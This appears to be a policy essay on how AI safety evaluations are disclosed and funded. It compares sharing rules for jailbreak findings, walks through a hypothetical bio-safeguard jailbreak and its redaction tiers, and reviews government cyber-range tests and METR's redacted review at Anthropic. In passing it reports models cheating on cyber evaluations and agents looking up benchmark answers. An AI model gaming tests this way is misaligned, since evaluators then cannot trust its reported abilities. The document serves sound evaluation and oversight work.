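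Reports on capability tests also need to mention any reward hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Where two sets of guidance draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum based its three tiers for biology results on expert discussions among its member companies. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It covers AI evaluations in general and distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the system's developers.

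Broadly, the Forum would publish a study's general method and main findings, but share full threat models and detailed methods only within trusted networks. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets should go only to people who need that information in order to act.

| Issue | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Share more widely only when confident that it is safe | Publish as much as possible and decide deliberately what to withhold |
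| Ways past safeguards | Private at first; wider sharing after a fix or a set time, such as 12 months | Developers and trusted government institutes; no set time |
| Dangerous test questions | Publish an example with the hazardous details removed | Describe how the questions were made and checked, possibly with invented examples |
| Elicitation | Details for trusted networks only | Publish prompts and settings unless they would help an attacker |
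| Other reasons for withholding | Commercial ownership of data and tests | Keeping test questions out of future training data |
| Conflicts of interest | Not on the list of things to publish | Always disclose |

The different defaults matter most when nobody is sure whether a detail is dangerous, because the Forum would keep it private while ISED would lean towards publishing it. The Forum has some reason to be more cautious. It deals only with biology, where a mistake could kill many people, and a published method can't be taken back. It also worries about "attention hazards", in which a report gives people the idea of misusing a model even if it contains no instructions. But the Forum's members are the companies whose models are being tested, and they would benefit commercially from some of this secrecy.

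The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but says there was not enough consensus to put these in the public tier. It suggests that a developer might instead publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. This seems a good compromise, because readers could tell from the hours alone if a developer had made only a half-hearted attempt.

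ISED adds that evaluators should consider what readers could infer from the details they publish. For example, naming either the topic of a successful attack or the filter that failed might be safe, but naming both might tell an attacker where to start.

Both sets of guidance would let developers and governments see the details of an attack. The Forum also suggests sharing them more widely after a fix, much as cybersecurity researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it once the company has repaired it. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far such practices can help with AI safeguards.

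The comparison has limits. A software patch may close a hole completely, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones open, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. The 12-month limit also makes little sense for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded, and an attack on them may work just as well a year later.

### One finding in three versions

In a hypothetical test, two biologists and two specialists in AI safeguards spend a total of 120 hours testing a new model. They find a wording that gets past the safeguards and try it on 50 dangerous biology questions that the model normally refuses. The model gives useful answers to 18 of them (36%, 95% confidence interval about 23% to 49%), and the biologists judge six of these to be serious help. The developer changes its filters, and the wording then fails on all 50. In another 40 hours, the testers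 find a variant that works on three of the questions.

| Detail | Public | Vetted evaluator | Developer with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | The testers' expertise, 120 hours before the fix and 40 after it | Also the general approaches they tried | Also the full record of their work |
| System | The model version and active safeguards | Also the testers' access and settings | Also which safeguard failed and the internal rules it applied |
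| Questions | One harmless example | All 50, with the threat scenario | All 50, with the model's answers |
| Severity | Six of the 18 useful answers were serious | The grading guide and each biologist's marks | Also the dangerous parts of each answer |
| Fix | The original attack now fails on all 50; testers expect to find others | Also the variant's success on three questions | Also how the variant works |
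| Wording | Withheld | Withheld, unless the evaluator has to retest it | Both versions in full |

The developer should publish the first column only after it has blocked the original attack. The variant is harder, because the Forum would keep findings that point to an exploitable flaw private until the developer has fixed it. Under a strict reading, the public might learn of the successful fix but not of the remaining problem. OpenAI set a better example when it admitted that AISI expected more jailbreaks, because it warned readers without giving them a method.

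A cost per success would also be useful if the report explains what the cost includes. If the testers cost $150 an hour, finding the first attack cost $18,000, or $1,000 for each of the 18 successes. But if each attempt costs 50 cents to run, someone who already has the wording would pay only about $1.40 per success. An amateur might therefore give up before finding the attack, but a leak of the wording could do a lot of damage because others could then reuse it cheaply.

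With the second version, an evaluator could check whether the 50 questions are dangerous and whether the biologists graded the answers fairly. If the evaluator thought only two of the six answers were serious, it could say so publicly without quoting any of them.

The developer needs the third version to repair the safeguards, and government testers could use it to check whether the same attack works on other companies' models. These testers may also need access to the system itself. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of them, models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also turned off selected protections so that AISI could test parts of the system separately.

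### What governments have published

Two recent government reports on cyber capabilities include most of the details that readers need. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, compared with six and seven out of 10 for the two best models in earlier tests.

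The institutes gave the computing limit per attempt and explained that they had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They also warned that the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route for the attacker. These details let readers see that Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network, and that they can learn little from the result about a well-defended one. Readers can also see that the success rate is very uncertain, because one success in 10 attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

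The institutes also tested how well the models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI had measured 21.4% on the same public benchmark earlier in July. The difference may come from the setup, and it is a reason to be careful about small gaps between models, even in government-run tests.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation, a network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut short one other run, which AISI reported separately instead of counting it as a failure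 of the model.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the median time and cost per success. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The two models would have looked equally capable if only their success rates had been reported.

AISI also disclosed several facts that make the result less alarming. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

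These reports are closer to benchmarks than most red-teaming is, because the institutes gave several models the same network and the same goal. This makes the results easier to compare and publish. A search for new ways past a model's safeguards has no fixed set of tasks, so a report on one depends more on how well it describes the testers' effort.

### Can secrecy hide weak testing?

A company could ask two inexperienced testers to spend an afternoon on a model, find nothing and withhold the details, citing safety. Its public report might look much the same as one from a company that had employed 20 specialists for a month. Companies have a strong incentive to do this, because weak testing is cheaper and produces more reassuring results.

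Government evaluators can also be vaguer than they need to be. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI disclosed that its test of cyber safeguards used 30 harmful requests and the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. But it described its biology test in two sentences and left out even the number of questions, which it could have published safely.

Even a fully reported test may be weak. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in practice. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's test, but never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved developing cyberattacks. Publishing only the first result would have made its safeguards look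 much better than they were.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that vetted readers can check material the public cannot see. AISI's work on GPT-5.6 supports this. OpenAI let AISI examine the safeguards closely, AISI kept finding jailbreaks, and the public learned how quickly it had found them but not how they worked. AISI can also compare companies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's conclusion that differences in the strength of safeguards are "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" has gone into them.

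But the reply works only if the vetted readers have access to the model and can tell the public what they concluded. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI said that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October, a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the announcement did not name all of them. AISI gets access before release under voluntary agreements, so it could lose that access if a company or the US government changed its mind.

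Developers could answer much of the objection without vetted readers by publishing the testers' hours, expertise and access, the number of attempts and the results of retesting. These details are rarely dangerous to disclose, and they would show whether the testing was brief or done by inexperienced testers. Vetted readers are still needed to judge whether the secret questions and answers are as dangerous, or as harmless, as the developer claims.

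## How do rising evaluation costs limit disclosure?

Some evidence is missing from public reports because nobody has produced it. The tests that would be most useful to outsiders, such as uplift trials and long tests of AI agents, are among the slowest and most expensive. More money would not solve the whole problem, because testers are also short of skilled staff and of time with the models.

### Building a test and running it

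A benchmark costs a lot to build but much less to run on another model, whereas an uplift study needs people to do the work again each time. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to a post for METR by a co-author of the trial. By the post's figures, the trial cost more than the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark (about $2.9 million).

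The table compares these figures with the costs of running some AI agent tests, taken from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge per token.

| Test | What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | Designing the trial and running it once | $1.9 million |
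| Virology Capabilities Test | Building the benchmark | About $0.4 million |
| LAB-Bench | Building the benchmark | $2.9 million |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Running nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
| PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate 20 AI papers | Testing one agent | About $9,500 |
| GAIA, a test of web search and reasoning | Testing one agent | $8 to $2,829 |
| AISI's cyber tasks | One attempt at one task, with up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average |

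A benchmark's cost per model depends on how long the benchmark stays useful. If developers use a $2.9 million benchmark on 20 models, building it costs $145,000 per model. If it becomes too easy for the best models after four releases, the cost per model is $725,000. METR's post argues that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly cost of benchmarks closer to that of trials.

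*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing worn-out benchmarks will become increasingly expensive. Only people with years of experience in a difficult field can write questions that the best models still fail, and more funding can't quickly increase the number of such people. The argument depends on the cost of a new question rising at an increasing rate as models improve, which is plausible but hard to measure.

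Some benchmark questions are expensive because they rely on unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on such flaws. He said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone tested a model. Publishing one as an example question would let the software's maker fix the flaw, and the evaluator would lose an expensive question.

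According to METR's post, a shortage of talent, especially of people who excel at running operations, is a bigger barrier to new trials than cost. Active Site's team had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Someone also has to search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice from the models. The post advertises jobs at Active Site, but its argument is reasonable, since $1.9 million is a modest sum for a large AI company and experienced staff are hard to find.

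An eight-week trial also can't fit into the days or few weeks that companies typically leave between finishing a model and planning its release, however much funding it has. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

### The price of a more precise trial

The cost of a trial matters more if readers want it to detect small effects. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that 21.6-point difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the control group completed them.

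Suppose another trial has the same 6.6% success rate in its control group. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance, two-sided). The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model, p₂ is the rate with it, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 76 people per group, the trial can reliably detect only a rise of about 15 points or more, which means a p₂ of at least about 22%. Detecting a rise of 10 points takes about 160 people per group, and detecting 5 points takes about 515, or 1,030 in total. Active Site used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. This would lower the detectable rise with 76 people per group to about 13.5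 points, and the number needed to detect 5 points to about 400 per group.

A 5-point rise would mean that about 75% more beginners succeed, which could matter a great deal if the task were part of making a weapon. By the same approximation, a trial with 76 people per group would detect a rise of that size only about one time in five.

If costs rose in proportion to the number of people, a trial with 1,030 participants would cost about $12.8 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because researchers could reuse the tasks and procedures. But they would still have to pay for everyone's time, and participants in Active Site's trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. At that rate, 1,030 people would spend over 150,000 hours in the laboratory. Money may therefore be a bigger barrier to a precise trial than it was to Active Site's.

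METR's post says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. This is true if everyone can use all the models, as in Active Site's trial, but then nobody can tell how much each model helped. To measure that, researchers would need a separate group for each model, with about 515 people in each to detect a 5-point rise.

Researchers can also get more information from each person by recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, but readers then have to decide how dangerous partial progress is.

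### Why tests of AI agents became expensive

An AI agent often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Running a single benchmark's tasks one after another could take weeks, so the team wrote software to spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

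Prices vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The choice of harness can also multiply the cost of a test by 10, according to Hugging Face.

The $40,000 paid for only one run per task in each setup. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would cost about $320,000. To show why repeats matter, it cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each run, the agent would have passed all eight runs on only about 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). It must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and one run per task can't show which ones.

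Researchers have found ways to cut the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports cutting costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, by keeping just the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This works for ranking models but seems risky for safety tests, because it removes the tasks that earlier agents almost never solved, and solving one of those could be the first sign of a new dangerous ability.

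A cheaper version of a test can also measure something different. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that costs less than half as much because it grades the agent's code for replicating papers without running it. A good score on that version is weaker evidence that the agent can reproduce the research.

Spending more does not guarantee a better test. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most comparisons. On one web benchmark, one run cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another, with a different model and harness, cost $171 and scored 42%. A developer that reports only its spending has therefore not shown that it got the best performance out of its model.

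### How the token budget changes the score

More computing power helps on many tasks if an agent can use it to keep working and correct its mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on cyber tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so AISI would have recorded these tasks as failures under the lower limit.

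Longer tasks can need even larger token budgets. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models kept making progress between 10 million and 100 million tokens on a 32-step simulated network attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of 10 attempts, and AISI expected it to do better with a budget above 100 million tokens. No model AISI tested had completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

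McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. They gave six models larger budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
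| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. In half of the runs, models were told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the average gain from 8.3 to 15.5 points. A user who cannot check the model's answers would see a gain closer to the lower figure.

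Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated that the best recent models had an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. This is because newer models make better use of extra tokens, and because a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

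In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. AISI therefore wants evaluators to publish how the score changes with the budget, so that readers can see whether it was still rising when testing stopped.

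Expensive tests can also give early warning of capabilities that will soon be cheap to use. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reported that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, something that costs $1,000 today would cost between about $1 and $111 next year. The trend is uncertain, as the wide range shows, but even at the slow end, a test limited to what most people can afford today would soon be out of date. Cottier thought thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

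### Short access and usage limits

AISI's cyber test set has 71 tasks, so at $10 per attempt, five attempts at each task would cost about $3,550 per model. Money is not the main obstacle to these tests, and getting enough access can be harder.

In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits its use. They quickly reach the limit and cannot finish large evaluations before the model comes out.

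Suppose a developer allows testers 2 million tokens a minute. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could take 17.75 billion tokens. One tester would need just over six days of continuous use. If four testers shared that limit equally, each would need almost 25 days. Many attempts would finish early, but even half of those 25 days would be far too long for SecureBio, which had four business days with Astra.

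Testers may have little power to object. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to private models voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. An evaluator who complains publicly about a usage limit might lose access to the next model, although Chan did not describe a case of this.

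### What this does to published evidence

The clearest effect is that results describe outdated models. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. The trial was still useful as a baseline, but it did not measure how much the newest models helped beginners.

Samples that are too small have also produced null results. Hong and colleagues say their own trial had too little power to detect significant effects. Cost only partly explains this, because they chose the sample size to detect a larger effect from a higher baseline. AISI gave three older models 15 attempts each at the 32-step attack with up to 10 million tokens, but only five each with up to 100 million. AISI does not explain the reduction, but it was probably meant to save money or time.

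Small trials can also suit a developer, because they cost less and are more likely to find no significant difference. With 25 people per group, a trial would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 22%. Even if a company ran such a trial in good faith and published it in full, readers would learn very little from a null result. No evidence shows that developers deliberately run small trials to get null results.

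There is some direct evidence that outsiders cannot afford to fill the gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used Holistic Agent Leaderboard data in which only nine of 54 models had results for all nine benchmarks. It attributes the many missing results to the expense of testing agents. Hugging Face says that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems. Even so, at least one independent researcher reproduced the leaderboard's tests, for about $46,000.

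Repeating a human trial is harder. Outsiders would need a laboratory and many months. To copy Active Site's design, they would also need models without their safety classifiers, which they couldn't buy if the developers refused to provide them.

A legal duty to publish every result could also discourage testing. A trial might cost millions of dollars and produce an ambiguous result that attracts lawsuits or bad press, while a company that runs no trial has nothing to publish. This is an inference from companies' incentives, and no company is publicly known to have cancelled a test for this reason. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by requiring certain tests, or by making companies list the important ones they did not run.

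### Pooled trials

METR's post proposes running a large trial of several companies' models about twice a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were a good guide to what people can do. AI companies could pay jointly, or government institutes could run the trials. If each trial cost as much as Active Site's, two a year would cost $3.8 million, or $760,000 each if five companies split the bill equally.

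This is a sensible way to share the fixed costs, and one experienced team could improve its methods over several trials. But two trials a year would produce only six results in three years, which is little evidence of how well benchmarks predict uplift, especially if each trial is small. The team would also have to publish faster than Hong and colleagues, who took about six months, because at that pace each result would come out as the next trial was ending.

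The proposal works only if companies can act on bad trial results after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a danger, but open-weight models would need stronger evidence before release. The author accepts this limit and says the proposal would also not work if a few months of extra risk were intolerable.

Joint funding makes the trial less dependent on any one company, but the companies still share an interest in reassuring results. A pooled trial could limit funders to an advisory role, as Active Site's trial did, with a written guarantee that they cannot block publication.

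### Stopping rules that save computing power

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, even though some results become clear much sooner than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free tool that ends testing when further repeats would add little. After each batch of results, it estimates a range for the model's true score. It stops testing a task or group of tasks once that range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking.

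Pilditch tested the tool on questions and writing tasks, with about 200 items repeated 10 times each. With a target range five points wide, the tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. Its scores differed from the full test's by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Optstop could stop before seeing a rare success. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 200 attempts, 50 failures in a row would not be surprising. So when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times as wide as it is, which delays stopping. The lowest score in the main experiment was about 5%, so it never triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

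The main experiment didn't include long agent tasks, and Pilditch expects smaller savings when evaluators plan fewer tasks or repeats. In one simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. These are good reasons to disclose the stopping rule along with the score. The tool records every decision to stop, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests first running the tool in the background during a full test to see what it would have saved.

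*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a different method, which stops an agent partway through a task once a program predicts with high confidence that the agent will succeed or fail. The program bases its predictions on other agents' runs. In tests on three benchmarks, the method used fewer steps and tokens while largely preserving success rates and rankings. It might work less well for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A new model that would recover from an early mistake after 40 million tokens could look much like an older model that never recovers, so the program might stop the new model too early.

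Neither method helps much with a trial like Active Site's, in which everyone takes part at the same time. Researchers could recruit people in smaller batches and stop once the answer is clear, but they would have to decide in advance when to check the results and what would justify stopping. Otherwise they might stop when the results look clear only by chance.

### Sharing the records of each run

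Outsiders can also save money by reusing tests that others have paid for. Hugging Face complains that laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for overlapping tests because each publishes only a final score. If they shared the record of every run, others could check the grading, look for cheating or study which tasks were unreliable.

Publishing logs lets other researchers study evaluation runs without paying to repeat them. Kapoor and colleagues published all the logs from their leaderboard, about 2.5 billion tokens, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* later analysed 29,923 of the leaderboard's runs. Repeating those runs at the original average of $1.84 each would have cost about $55,000. The logs also helped Kapoor and colleagues discover that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, which would have been hard to see from the scores.

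Shared records are most useful in a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a format that includes results for individual questions as well as averages, and a public collection for storing them. Hugging Face's article promotes this project, so its assessment of the project's value is not neutral. *Messier* (2026), a separate public collection of agent results, includes new evaluations that cost about $10,000 to run.

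Logs of dangerous tests need more care, because a record of a successful cyberattack could serve as instructions. Developers could give those logs to vetted evaluators and publish only the result, cost and number of tokens for each run. Logs can't show what the model would have done with better prompts or a larger budget, so outsiders still need access to the model to test that.

### Computing credits from developers

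A developer could give outside evaluators free use of its models, which would probably cost it less than the list price. If a GAIA test costs up to $2,829, a few thousand dollars in credits could pay for one that a university group could not otherwise afford. Credits would not help much if the evaluator still had only four days for testing or soon reached a usage limit, so the developer would also have to allow more time and usage.

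The main problem with developers giving evaluators credits is that the developer would be paying for tests of its own product. It could give more to friendly evaluators, or stop giving credits after a critical report. Evaluators might then soften their conclusions without being asked, since they already depend on the company for access. The developer might also be able to see the test questions in its usage records.

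Several companies could instead pay into a common fund run by an independent body, which would choose the evaluators and set the amounts before anyone saw the results. Each report should state how much credit the evaluator received, what the limits were and whether the money ran out before testing finished. Readers would then know to treat a null result with caution if, for example, the evaluator planned 10 attempts per task but could afford only three.

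## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

Even an evaluator with enough money, time and access may not be free to publish what it learns. Companies usually share internal data only with evaluators who agree not to publish confidential information without the company's consent. METR accepted terms like these for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

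### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it down.

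*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks and figures on the computing power Anthropic used for training. METR could also see how many people Anthropic employed, how much code they produced and how much the company spent on running AI agents. Anthropic also provided its own analysis, including forecasts for a future model and surveys of how much AI helped each team.

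METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share data because it was too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. This must have saved METR a lot of time, but it also meant that much of what METR learned came through two employees. The Indian Express reported that METR itself called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow".

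Anthropic did not pay METR, which lives on donations. It did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At those two speeds, a year of work would produce as much progress as about 16 months or three years at the earlier rate.

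The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval describes the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

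Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer models, Infobae reports. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores make that much harder to believe, and nobody outside the company could have measured them.

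METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the figure is 1.5. The share matters for forecasting because help from AI is likely to grow as the models improve, while a one-off change, such as a better way of organising teams, gives no reason to expect further acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

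The baseline also includes some help from AI, because researchers were already using it before October 2025. METR's figure therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic would work without AI.

METR gave little weight to the staff polls behind the 12-fold productivity figure. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported gains half as large. The polls and interviews were at least compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress, but METR found them hard to interpret.

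METR also gave reasons why its main estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become at other work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. The estimate may instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

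METR's team did not fully agree. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreements, and Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the staff on the project estimated a doubling. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the internal evidence seems to have changed some minds at METR.

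### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

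METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. News reports and Anthropic's own statement give further indications of what is missing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions kept METR from communicating more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The broad pattern is as follows:

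| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The growth in index scores, with its confidence interval | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| What is causing the acceleration? | A guess that about 80% comes from AI, and confidence that faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Details of exactly what is driving it |
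| Will it continue? | A statement that METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| What did METR see? | A summary of the types of data and the number of interviews | The detailed description of the data |

The evidence on the speed of improvement is the easiest for outsiders to assess. Someone who distrusts the figure of 1.9 can point to the result of 1.4 for all developers, or object that the index leaves out open-ended work. But METR's analyses gave results as low as 1.1, and the low figure it mentioned in its conclusion was 1.3. Readers still can't tell whether the redacted evidence gave METR good reason to discount the lowest results.

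The conclusion about bottlenecks is the hardest for readers to judge. METR looked at whether a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas might slow Anthropic down, and saw no evidence that one would. It also said that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail. Readers without that detail therefore have almost no basis for an opinion of their own.

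Redactions do less damage when the evidence has only one reasonable interpretation. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network in six of ten attempts, readers mainly have to trust that the evaluator counted honestly. Much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers there and at METR were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty, which METR said they would have to do "much more than would be ideal".

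### Two versions of one risk report

METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had published one version of the report and given METR a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

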